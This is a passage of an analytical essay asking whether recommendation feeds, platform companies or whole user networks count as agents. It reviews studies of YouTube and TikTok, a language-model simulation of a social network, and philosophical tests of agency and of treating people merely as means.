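*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) argues that counting clicks on recommendations is a poor way to measure how much they change what users do. By that count, recommenders account for roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue. But someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. To measure the recommendation's effect, researchers have to know what the shopper would have done without it.

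Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to approach the problem. They picked 125 YouTube viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. In 32 of these the news was almost all centrist, and in the other 93 it leaned heavily to the far right. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of these three, one always chose the first recommendation beside the video, one chose at random from the top 30 there, and one chose at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

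The accounts that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had watched. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the first 60 videos. Twenty more far-right videos among those 60 widened the gap by roughly 0.04 to 0.06, on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08.

In a second experiment, accounts switched from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations resembled a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

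Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender, if anything, makes their viewing more moderate. They add that when Parler, a right-wing social network, shut down, its users found conspiracy theories elsewhere and watched about as many as before.

The experiment left out phones, scored whole channels instead of individual videos, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. A bigger limitation is that it took place in early 2023, so its results provide no evidence about the recommender YouTube used before changing its algorithm in 2019. YouTube claimed that the change cut the time people spent on "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. If that figure is right, it is a problem for sceptics, because changing the recommendations would have made a large difference to what people watched.

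### How closely TikTok follows its users

TikTok is a harder case for sceptics, because its users do less of the choosing. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) studied viewing histories that 347 people had requested from TikTok under European data protection law and donated to research. The researchers analysed the first 1,000 videos for each of the 220 people who had seen that many. They counted a video as personalised if they could link it to the person's past behaviour, for example because it shared a hashtag with a video the person had recently liked or watched to the end.

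A little over half of the videos passed this test. But when the researchers shuffled videos between users at random, about 20% still passed, because unrelated videos often share hashtags. Allowing for such coincidences, they estimate that TikTok acted on users' known interests in 30–50% of its recommendations.

A sceptic can argue that users steer a good part of what they see, although on the same estimate at least half of the recommendations were not based on the user's known interests. Vombatkere and colleagues suggest that TikTok uses these videos to discover new interests or to keep people watching through variety. The true share of personalised videos could be higher, because TikTok's models may detect similarities that hashtags don't capture. The donors were not a representative sample, and nobody outside the company can check which videos it personalised.

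The study also compared the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds to the quarter with the least. The first group liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. Accounts the user followed supplied 30% of the first group's videos and 2% of the second's. This seems to support the sceptical case, since liking and following are deliberate acts. But the researchers also used both acts to test for personalisation, so the result partly follows from their method.

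In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated this and an earlier study with new automated accounts on TikTok's website and got a different result: watching a video now had the strongest effect, especially when the account watched longer or more than once. They warn that TikTok may have ignored some of their accounts' likes and follows, and that the choice of measure could completely change the findings. If watching does matter most, people steer TikTok largely without intending to.

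### Users who train their feeds

Some users do intend to steer the algorithm. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people use a music player they had built. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. After one session of normal listening, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes, then listened again. People who read that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it relied on listening time. The researchers controlled the actual recommendations, so the difference came from what people believed about the algorithm. People who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not.

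Nearly half of the participants said they did this sort of thing on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. Others kept separate accounts for different moods or used a private browsing window.

This is good evidence that users are agents in a demanding sense, because they form a theory of how the system works, plan several steps ahead and give up something now for better recommendations later. But it also weakens another part of the sceptical case, because if people hide what they like, their clicks are a poor record of their preferences. Cen and colleagues argue that behaviour under one algorithm does not show how the same person would behave under another. The participants also had an advantage over most users because someone had told them what the algorithm noticed.

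Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how much control TikTok's users have. They ran the app on simulated phones and gave each account an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then made copies of each account with the same viewing history. On some copies they skipped every video on the topic, and on others they marked each one as "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how much of the topic appeared in the feed over the next 200 videos, and marking videos usually worked better. TikTok puts the "Not Interested" button in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video, where many people may never find it.

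In the last stage, some copies started watching the topic again, and many of their feeds soon filled up with it, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. A sceptic can fairly say that the feed was responding to what the account did, but it gave more weight to the recent watching than to the earlier refusals. Someone who has decided to give up fitness videos, and then watches a few when she is tired, would probably want her earlier refusals to count for more.

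### A network of simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) asked whether the familiar faults of social media would appear on a very simple platform. They created 500 simulated users, each played by a language model with a personality based on a respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost another user's post or follow another user.

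Over five runs, the users divided along party lines: by the researchers' index, about 92% of follows were between people with the same political affiliation. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

The researchers' claim that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms is not quite accurate, because the software used a crude form of engagement ranking. Each user saw ten posts at a time, and five of them were posts from strangers that the software favoured because other users had reposted them.

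A better test is the version that showed strangers' posts newest first. Attention became much more equal. The most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, and the Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has the same number and 1 when one person has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. However, users were as politically divided as before, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. In this simulation, engagement ranking caused much of the inequality but not the political division.

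The researchers also tried showing users more posts from the other side, which did very little because users went on engaging with posts from their own. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened the link between partisanship and influence and slightly reduced the division, though about 87% of follows still stayed within one affiliation. It also concentrated attention on a small number of posts.

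Larooij and Törnberg attribute the division to a feedback loop. People repost what provokes them, and others discover and follow new accounts through those reposts. This supports the sceptical case because the loop can run without a company promoting conflict. But none of the simulated users was trying to divide the network either, and somebody has to decide to give a platform a repost button. The result fits the view that the whole network is the agent at least as well as the view that only users are.

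It is also unclear how far the result applies to people. Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of angry, divided social media, so they may have reproduced the behavior it describes. Two other language models produced the same pattern, but they learned from similar text, so the doubt remains. The researchers call their findings a starting point. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses simulations of this kind only to compare possible interventions before trying them on people.

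### WhatsApp as a comparison

A real service without a ranked feed is better evidence than a simulated one. WhatsApp shows the messages in a chat in the order they arrive, and for most of its history it carried no advertisements. In 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed people they took for kidnappers.

Tristan Harris, a former Google designer who appears in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020), blames many of social media's harms on the competition for attention. An interviewer suggested to him that WhatsApp was a kind of control group. If it had similar effects without advertisements or a recommender, perhaps those features were not the cause. Harris agreed that WhatsApp had terrible effects, which strengthens the objection.

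The comparison shows that rumours can spread and do great harm without a ranking system. Ranking could still make a difference where it exists, just as smoking can cause lung cancer even though people who never smoked also get it. WhatsApp's design also mattered. After the killings, the company stopped users from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once, first in India and later everywhere. Still, the sceptical view describes WhatsApp well, because people write the messages and choose who gets them, and no software ranks them by how likely they are to hold a reader's attention.

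### Markets, bureaucracies and feeds

Sceptics who deny that a platform is an agent need to say what it is instead. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) offers an answer for large AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It compares them to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into a form that others can use. Someone buying copper needs to know only the price, which reflects the decisions of miners and manufacturers she has never heard of. A large model condenses text in a similar way, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

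They argue that people mistake such systems for agents because characters in stories are easier to think about than large social systems. They also argue that large models in 2025 were still very far from being able to perceive and act on a changing world, revise their ideas about it and come up with new goals, as people and other animals can. That second argument is less convincing now that companies build software agents on language models, including some that help Meta's engineers test changes to its ranking.

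Only part of Farrell and colleagues' argument applies to feeds, which they were not writing about. A ranking system does condense the reactions of millions of people. But it also registers how each person reacts and changes what it shows them next, so it meets more of the paper's conditions for agency than a model that only produces text. Staff supply its goals, so it does not come up with new ones.

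The comparison with a market is weaker still. In a competitive market nobody sets the price of copper, but Facebook's staff decided in 2018 that a comment of a few words could count as much as 30 likes in ranking posts. In this respect a feed is more like a bureaucracy, because people are in charge of it.

In his talk *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes his co-author Cosma Shalizi, who wrote that markets and bureaucracies have a "drive" to expand. Shalizi chose the word because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human. If a feed has a drive towards engagement in this sense, the dispute with Cristianini and colleagues is partly about words, since their broad definition of a goal would cover it. Farrell still thinks such systems can crush people, because they cannot care about them.

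### Choosing from someone else's menu

Much of the evidence for the sceptical view consists of records of what people chose, and a choice shows only what someone preferred among the options she had. Suppose a woman would most like to read a post from a friend, then a story about a celebrity quarrel, and last an advertisement for shoes. If her feed shows her only the story and the advertisement, she will freely choose the story, and the platform will record an interest in celebrity quarrels, even though she would rather have read her friend's post.

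The same problem affects the YouTube experiment. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a person's "preference" as the gap between what he watched and what an account that followed recommendations watched. But he chose many of his videos from menus that YouTube had arranged. The experiment would give the same result for two men with identical viewing histories, even if one held far-right views before he ever used YouTube and the other acquired them during a year of following its recommendations. It measures what recommendations do over the next 60 videos, not how the men came to want what they want. Earlier studies that followed real viewers for months partly address this. They found that people did not, on average, watch more radical videos over time, and that what they watched on YouTube closely matched what they read elsewhere.

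A sceptic can reply that everybody chooses from options that someone else has selected. Newspaper editors decide what to print and supermarket managers decide what to stock, yet readers and shoppers still make their own decisions. Users can also search, follow other accounts or open a different app. This is a good answer to the claim that feeds control what people do. But a manager who puts sweets beside the till has also acted, even though each customer decides whether to buy them. Evidence that users act therefore doesn't rule out that the company is acting too.

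The more users can decide what a platform is for, the better the word "tool" fits it. WhatsApp's users decide almost everything that matters. Readers of Reddit's old "hot" list could not change its formula, but they supplied the votes it used. TikTok's users can send it signals by watching, skipping or pressing a feedback button, but they cannot change the objective those signals serve. Many people would want to be paid to give up apps like these and also say they would like to use them less, which people rarely say about a tool.

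## Which tests of agency the three candidates pass

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many tests of agency, and a thermostat passes some of them. The tests below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest. The ranking system, the company and the whole network all pass the easiest one, but their results start to differ soon after it.

### Doing better than chance

Cristianini and colleagues count any system as having a goal if it brings about some outcome more often than chance would, as a thermostat does. The ranking system passes this test by sorting posts, and the company passes by keeping whichever versions do better in A/B tests. The whole network of software, staff and users also passes, because it produces more activity than it would if posts appeared in random order.

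Doing better than random choice at reaching a goal means little, because almost any behaviour reliably produces some outcome that could be called its goal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, can be described as having the goal of 20 degrees. If it had 20 settings, random choice would select that temperature one time in 20, while the broken thermostat is set to it every time. Cristianini and colleagues can exclude this case because they also require an agent's choices to depend on what happens around it.

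A harder problem is that any behaviour fits more than one goal. Computer scientists who try to infer goals from behaviour have known since the 1990s that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every choice equally good. To choose between goals, a researcher has to add some principle, such as preferring the simplest goal that fits. Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary and conclude that something is an agent only relative to choices of this kind, which they call a frame.

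### The intentional stance

One such principle is usefulness. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we rely on the laws of nature, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on a burner. In the design stance, we assume that the thing works as its makers intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. A chess player does this when he reasons that the computer won't take his knight because it would then lose a rook.

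Dennett held that a thing really has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. He imagined Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth but have never thought of people as having minds. A human overhears a woman asking her husband on the telephone to bring home some wine, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with a bottle in it. The Martians can make the same prediction only by an enormous calculation. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett says the human's success would seem marvellous and inexplicable to anyone without the strategy. The prediction would still come true if the husband took a different route home.

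Dennett applied the intentional stance widely, even to clams, thermostats and lightning. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the idea a matter of degree. Its formula measures how goal-directed a system is, whether researchers know the goal or have only a set of candidates. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, set a stricter condition, that a system's wants must unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. But all of it can be explained by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. A thermostat fails the condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does, and talk of its wants adds nothing to that explanation.

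By Bennett's standard, most feeds are closer to the thermostat. Someone who knows how X's software scores posts can predict its behaviour better than someone who knows only that it "wants" users to stay. Treating a program as if it had wants is more useful when the program plans ahead. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the program showed left-wing users right-wing posts and later gave them the left-wing posts they now clicked on more. The rule that a feed shows people what they already like would not predict the right-wing posts. A person who assumed that the program wanted clicks, and knew what made these users click, could have predicted both steps.

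The company passes more easily. Nobody could have predicted from the code that Facebook's staff would worry about how the weight given to angry reactions looked in public. Predicting that requires assuming that somebody cared about the company's reputation. List and Pettit point out that a group can hold a view most of its members reject, which gives some reason to attribute the concern to the company, though a sceptic will attribute it only to particular managers.

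The evidence is mixed for the whole network. After Facebook gave comments more weight in its ranking in 2018, an observer who treated the platform and its users as a single agent that wanted comments could have guessed that it would produce more divisive posts. He could have done so without knowing whether BuzzFeed or a Polish political party would write them, just as the human in Dennett's example did not need to know the husband's route. But an economist could have made the same guess from the incentives of publishers and parties. Treating the network as a single agent works less well for the Reddit protest of 2023, when moderators closed communities and managers reopened them. An observer could predict both actions from the separate aims of the moderators and the company, but neither from a single set of aims for the whole site.

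### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* tests for agency by experiment rather than by usefulness. It defines agents as systems that would change how they choose if their actions had different effects. For example, a firm would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

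The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's probability of finding it is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it decides to go right and 0.30 if it decides to go left. Now suppose someone swaps the chances, so that the cheese is usually on the left. A live mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left, which makes it an agent by this test. A clockwork mouse that always goes right is not an agent, even though it did equally well before the swap. It will now find the cheese only 30% of the time.

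A ranking model that engineers have stopped training resembles the clockwork mouse. Take the two invented posts again, with a comment worth 15 likes. Post A scored 0.35, and post B scored 0.95 because it had a 0.06 chance of a comment. Suppose readers get tired of posts like B and the true chance of a comment falls to 0.01. B is now worth 0.05 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.20, less than A. The frozen model still predicts 0.06 and puts B first. If engineers retrain the model on recent logs, it learns the new figure and puts A first. The model therefore passes the test only when combined with its retraining loop.

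*Discovering Agents* treats the thermostat in the same way. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. The paper concludes more generally that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

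Two details make the ranking system's result less certain. First, a frozen model can still respond to a user because its inputs include her recent actions, so it may show her fewer boats once she stops watching them. Abel and colleagues observe that one can call such a rule adaptive, because its output changes with its input, or fixed, because the same input always gives the same output. Second, the result depends on who controls retraining. If retraining happens automatically, the software passes by itself. If engineers decide when to retrain and check each new model before release, the system that adapts includes them and begins to look like the company.

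The result also depends on how detailed the description of the system is. In a common program design called actor-critic, the critic estimates how good each action would be, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. A detailed causal diagram shows the critic as an agent that aims for accurate estimates and the actor as a separate agent that aims for high ones. A coarser diagram shows the whole program as a single agent that pursues reward. A feed similarly separates predicting from sorting, so anyone who examined only the prediction models would miss the pursuit of engagement.

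When its 2018 change to the feed reduced daily use in India, Facebook revised its approach. That response comes close to demonstrating that the company passes.

Testing the whole network requires deciding what its actions are. If users are inside the network, a recommendation is an internal event, like a nerve signal, and the network acts only on outsiders such as advertisers or rival sites. If advertisers began to pay more to appear beside calm posts, the feed would probably become calmer, but mainly because the company's staff had changed it. The method also groups decisions by the goal they serve, and most users open the app for amusement or news, so in a detailed diagram it would tend to separate users from the feed. A coarser diagram might merge users and the feed into one agent. According to the paper, the method also makes the opposite mistake, treating a person and a robot with a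 shared goal as one agent. A result of "one agent" would therefore be unreliable even if every user wanted more engagement.

### Crook's eight dimensions

A single pass-or-fail test of agency hides differences between systems that are agents in some ways but not others. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Barnaby Crook surveys definitions of agency from philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and computer science and reduces them to eight dimensions. He then rates an imagined video recommender, of the kind YouTube might use, trained by reinforcement learning to maximise watch time.

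| Dimension | Meaning | Crook's rating of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about certain outcomes in varied conditions | High |
| Structural coherence | Its parts work together | High |
| Learning | Its behaviour changes with experience | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Its behaviour suits the context | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | It starts actions without prompting | Low to moderate |
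| Temporal coherence | Its earlier and later actions fit together | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity | It reflects on its goals and reasons | Very low |
| Embodiment | It has a body in an environment | Very low |

The system gets its high ratings because engineers train all its parts together to optimise a single number, and it learns to choose from a huge, constantly changing stock of videos. However, it needs more examples than an animal does and cannot apply what it learns to a different task. It works without supervision but does nothing until someone opens the app, which limits its autonomy. It can plan a sequence of videos, but it has no lasting memory that would make it the same individual over time. Crook compares the recommender with a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot, and calls his figures rough estimates. The recommender he rates plans further ahead than most feeds that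 companies have described, so a feed that predicts only the next reaction would get a lower rating for temporal coherence.

Crook does not rate companies or networks, but his definitions apply to them. A company starts projects unprompted, follows plans for years and holds meetings about its goals, so it would do better than the recommender on autonomy, temporal coherence and reflexivity. It would do worse on structural coherence, because its employees disagree and compete. The whole network would do well on learning and flexibility, because its users learn and adapt. It would do worst on structural coherence, because its users can refuse to cooperate, unlike the layers of a neural network. Reddit's moderators, for example, could shut down much of the site against the company's wishes.

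### Reasons, reflection and self-maintenance

Many philosophers would find all this too lenient, because they think an agent acts for reasons. A woman who closes the app because she is tired treats her tiredness as a reason to stop. A ranking system raises a post's score when a comment is likely, but nothing in the software treats comments as worth having. The company can pass if groups can have reasons. Facebook's managers, for example, had a reason for refusing to single out angry reactions in 2019. The members of the whole network have reasons for what they do, but the network has no way of weighing those reasons together.

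The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) whether a creature cares which of its desires it acts on. A man may want to keep scrolling and also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt used "wanton" for a creature that has desires but no such preferences about them, such as an animal or a very young child. He meant this condition to define a person and was willing to call wantons agents, so it is a very demanding test of agency.

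A ranking system is at most a wanton, because nothing in it could prefer a different objective. Facebook partly passes. Its staff debated what the feed was for and replaced one measure of success with another, but there is less evidence that the company ever questioned the aim of keeping people on Facebook. Users often have views about their own habits, but the whole network has no procedure for forming a view about its aim.

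*Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, offers a different test, based on biology, in which an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, be a source of activity in them and regulate that activity by norms. By doing so, it helps to keep itself going. Even a very simple cell that pumps ions out through its membrane can qualify. An agent can be the source of an activity without supplying the energy, as when a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends the account from simple cells to human autonomy.

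The first of these requirements excludes most machines. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every agent needed an observer to say where it ended, that observer would need another observer, and so on forever. They take from Hans Jonas the distinction between an artefact, which gets its identity from people, and an organism, which has its own.

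By this standard the ranking system fails, because engineers decide which programs belong to it. Good recommendations help keep a model in use, but only because staff choose to keep it. The company meets the standard better, because it decides whom to employ and its revenue pays for the staff and computers that bring in more revenue. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, but a company's identity also depends on courts, banks and customers recognising it.

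The whole network does surprisingly well at sustaining itself. Posts attract readers, readers attract advertisers, and the advertisers' money pays for the servers that carry the posts. When users left Digg after its redesign, this cycle began to reverse. The network does much worse at defining its own boundary, because the company decides who may have an account, and it is unclear whether someone who closes the app and goes to sleep has left the network.

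These demanding accounts can't be ranked from least to most strict. A bacterium maintains itself but doesn't reflect, while a company discusses its aims in meetings but has no membrane. The table gives the results for all the tests.

| Test | Ranking system | Company | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Intentional stance | Weakly, and better if it plans ahead | Passes | Partly |
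| Causal test | Fails if frozen, may pass with retraining | Passes | Only in a coarse description |
| Eight dimensions | Strong on goals and coherence, weak on reflection and embodiment | Stronger on autonomy and reflection, weaker on coherence | Strong on learning, weak on coherence |
| Acting for reasons | Fails | Passes if groups can have reasons | Fails |
| Reflecting on aims | Fails | Partly | Fails |
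| Self-maintenance | Fails | Mostly | Partly |

### Whether users are inside or outside the agent

Every test after the first is harder to apply when the system's boundary is unsettled. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what she is doing, the stick may be part of what acts and observes, or part of her surroundings. They add that important facts about an agent, such as which strategy is best for it, can change with the boundary.

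If a platform's users are parts of the agent, it is odd to say that the agent uses them, because we don't normally say that a body exploits its liver. If they are separate from it, the agent can use them, but then much of the intelligence that impresses people belongs to the users. A critic who counts users as part of the agent when explaining the platform's intelligence, but as separate when objecting to how it treats them, may be describing two different agents.

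The comparison between a platform and a body is weak. Unlike a liver cell, a TikTok user can leave, use Reddit on the same evening and make plans of their own. In these ways users are more like a supermarket's customers. The supermarket learns from them what to stock, but that doesn't make them part of it.

Employees are a more useful comparison. They are parts of a firm, but the firm can still use them because they have interests of their own, which may conflict with the firm's. The same is true of soldiers in an army. Defenders of the whole-network view can therefore answer the objection that nothing uses its own parts. They still have to explain why users are more like employees than customers, which is easier for Reddit's volunteer moderators than for someone who watches videos on a train.

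The objection that the ranking system borrows its intelligence from its users is only partly right, because the system has some competence of its own. A doctor learned medicine from other people, but the knowledge is now hers. A trained model likewise stores patterns from past reactions and could keep ranking existing posts for a while without new reactions. It would get worse as tastes changed and new subjects appeared, so it still needs a constant supply of reactions from its users.

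The agent's boundary could also depend on whose feed is being ranked. When the software ranks posts for one woman, it relies heavily on other people's past reactions to predict her behaviour. When it ranks posts for her neighbour, her reactions help predict the neighbour's behaviour. Each user would then face an agent made of the software and everyone else. This fits how collaborative filtering works, but it produces billions of overlapping agents, each leaving out a different person.

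### Agency between people and software

Some scholars avoid the dilemma by refusing to draw a boundary. In *Beyond possessive agency*, Mbioh (2025) argues that agency on TikTok and YouTube arises between the user and the algorithm and belongs to neither. He criticises British and European laws for treating agency as something each person possesses and platforms as separate tools. He borrows the idea of "intra-action" from the theorist Karen Barad, who uses it for relations that shape the things they connect, instead of linking things that already exist separately.

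Mbioh starts from the fact that the software learns from its viewers, so users train the system that keeps them and others watching. He imagines a woman whose marriage has collapsed. She might see advice from licensed therapists or from self-styled gurus who blame one partner for everything. What she lingers on affects what the system shows her next, and that affects what she comes to think about her marriage, so neither her intentions nor the code fixes the path in advance.

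This describes a feedback loop well, but Mbioh also makes a stronger claim that is harder to accept. He writes that the gap between what these systems predict and what people do is now negligible, and that they can predict with potentially over 90% accuracy what will keep someone engaged. Such a figure means little when engagement rates are as low as Narayanan reports. On a platform where people react to 1% of posts, a program that always predicted no reaction would be right 99% of the time and have no power over anyone. Mbioh also relies on the law of large numbers, but that law makes averages more predictable as the numbers grow, not individual cases. A casino, for example, can forecast its monthly takings closely but not a single spin of the wheel.

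Refusing to draw a boundary also causes a problem. To apply the causal test, we have to say whose actions would change, and to apply the intentional stance, we have to say what has the beliefs. An assemblage that shifts from moment to moment cannot pass or fail either test. Mbioh would probably reply that this is a fault in the tests. His account is more useful as a warning that what a user chooses and what a feed shows shape each other than as a way of finding out who did what.

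### Failing to recognise a feed as an agent

Crook thinks the feed's uneven profile is dangerous in itself. People recognise agents quickly and without thinking, mainly from a body, movement that starts by itself, pursuit of a goal and persistence over time. They then take precautions, as a runner does when she meets a growling dog and slows down or changes her route. Some of these signs also make an agent hard to deal with, but so do less visible traits, such as fast learning and flexible behaviour. A recommender has plenty of the less visible traits and few of the visible signs, so people don't become wary of it.

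The danger arises when the system is "adversarial" to its user, by which Crook means that it behaves as if maximising something that depends on her acting against her higher-order goals. These are the aims she endorses on reflection, such as her health or her career. He says that a system's profile helps to explain a harm when four conditions hold:

- The person suffers harm because she acts against her higher-order goals while using the system.
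- The system is adversarial to her in this sense.
- The harm would have been less, or absent, if the system had lacked its agent-like abilities.
- The harm would have been less, or absent, if she had recognised the system as an agent.

Crook argues that heavy use of video feeds plausibly meets all four, but the claim that feeds are adversarial is weaker than he suggests. A feed that maximises watch time gains as much from an hour someone is glad to have spent as from an hour she regrets, so its gain doesn't depend on her acting against her goals. Crook's definition fits a particular person's case only if most of the extra time the feed can get from her is time she would rather have spent otherwise.

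Crook calls the recognition condition the "most contentious" of the four. He supports it with experiments in which people respond differently to a system depending on how researchers describe it, but he accepts that this evidence is only suggestive. There is also some evidence against it, since the people in Cen and colleagues' study who try to train their feeds have plainly noticed that something is responding to them. Crook can reply that he means an automatic reaction, like the runner's to the dog, and that a person can know how a feed works without feeling any need for caution.

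If he is right, a clear sign that a feed is pursuing a goal should make people more careful. He suggests that the law could require such a sign. Researchers could test its effect by showing some users a notice that the feed adapts to keep them watching and others a notice that the company earns more when they stay. If both notices made users equally careful, people would need to recognise only that someone profits from their time, and the software's agency would add little to the effect.

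## What it would mean for a platform to use people

Critics who say that a platform uses people may mean that users supply something it needs, such as data, votes or posts. They may mean that it steers users into doing things they would not otherwise do. Or they may mean that it wrongs users by gaining at their expense or by treating them without proper regard. These claims need separate evidence because any of them can be true when another is false.

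A platform can get something useful from a person without steering her. Suppose a student watches a ten-part lecture course in order. Autoplay starts each lecture when the last one ends, but she would have started it herself anyway. The platform records that she skipped most of the fourth lecture and uses that record to decide what to show other people.

A baker has told the app that she wants to learn to make bread, and has turned on autoplay because her hands are covered in flour. After the video she chose, the app plays one about resting dough, which she would never have searched for. She watches it and bakes a better loaf. The platform has steered her, but toward the goal she gave it, and she lost nothing by it.

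A nurse who has to be up at six opens an app at eleven to watch one episode of a drama. Autoplay is on by default, so the next video starts after five seconds unless she taps the screen. Software that engineers trained to maximise watch time picks a video that opens with an argument, because people with her habits rarely stop those. She watches until one o'clock and regrets it in the morning. The company made autoplay the default because a test showed that people watched more with it on, and nobody there considered the effect on users' sleep.

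The nurse has supplied data, the platform has steered her, and she has lost sleep. It is harder to say whether anyone has wronged her. A company can also wrong a user without steering her, as it would if it sold the student's viewing history to her employer.

### Supplying what the platform needs

In everyday speech "she used me" is a complaint, but philosophers also use the word neutrally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, by Sam Kerstein, points out that waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get dinner. A person can also benefit from someone without using him, as when a runner enjoys the singing of a stranger on her route. On one account that Kerstein discusses, a person uses someone if she intentionally does something to or with him to achieve an end, and intends his presence or participation to contribute to that end. An usher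 who pushes a spectator aside to save a falling child does not use the spectator, because he is only in the way.

By this definition, the company uses the student if it records her viewing to improve its recommendations. Reddit more clearly uses its unpaid moderators, because it relies on their work. The ranking software can use people only if it can have intentions.

Kerstein leaves open whether using information about a person, such as her activity on social media, counts as using the person. One of his examples suggests why the question might matter little. Some lost hikers secretly follow a stranger who knows the way down a mountain. They use his knowledge without giving him a chance to refuse, but it would be odd to say that they wrong him. A platform that bases its recommendations on other people's viewing does much the same thing. Some philosophers would say that the hikers wrong the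 stranger only if he has a right to decide whether to help. If so, whether the platform wrongs the student by learning from her depends on what rights she has over the record.

### Merely as a means

Immanuel Kant held that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". This allows us to use people, as long as we also treat them as ends. His example of using someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he does not intend to. Kant wrote that the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment, and philosophers have interpreted the remark in several ways.

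According to O'Neill, one person uses another merely as a means if the other cannot prevent the use by refusing. A customer cannot refuse a repairman's lie about her refrigerator, because she does not know that it is a lie. The nurse can refuse the next episode by tapping the screen, but she cannot refuse to let the software exploit her habits, because she does not know that it does. Whether the company uses her merely as a means therefore depends on whether we take it to be offering her another episode or exploiting her habits.

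On another interpretation, whether the company uses the nurse merely as a means depends on whether she could share its immediate aim. The company wants her to keep watching, while she wants to be asleep by midnight, and she cannot rationally pursue both. If she would keep her own aim even after learning of the company's, the company is using her merely as a means. One objection is that, by this test, a chess player who tries to win a tournament also uses her opponent merely as a means, since the opponent cannot share that aim. But chess players know that they are opponents and have agreed to compete, whereas the nurse thought she was only being offered entertainment.

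Kleingeld instead asks whether someone who uses another person makes it a principle to do so only with that person's genuine consent. A company that turns autoplay on without asking, because people then watch more, seems to fail this test. A company that leaves autoplay off until people turn it on does better.

On Parfit's rough definition, we treat someone merely as a means if we use her and regard her as a tool, to be treated in whatever way best serves our aims. He imagines a gangster who sees a barista this way but pays for his coffee like anyone else. The gangster's attitude is ugly, but he does nothing wrong in buying coffee. Ranking software will show the nurse whatever best serves its objective, which fits part of the definition, but it has no attitude towards her. The definition therefore applies more naturally to the company.

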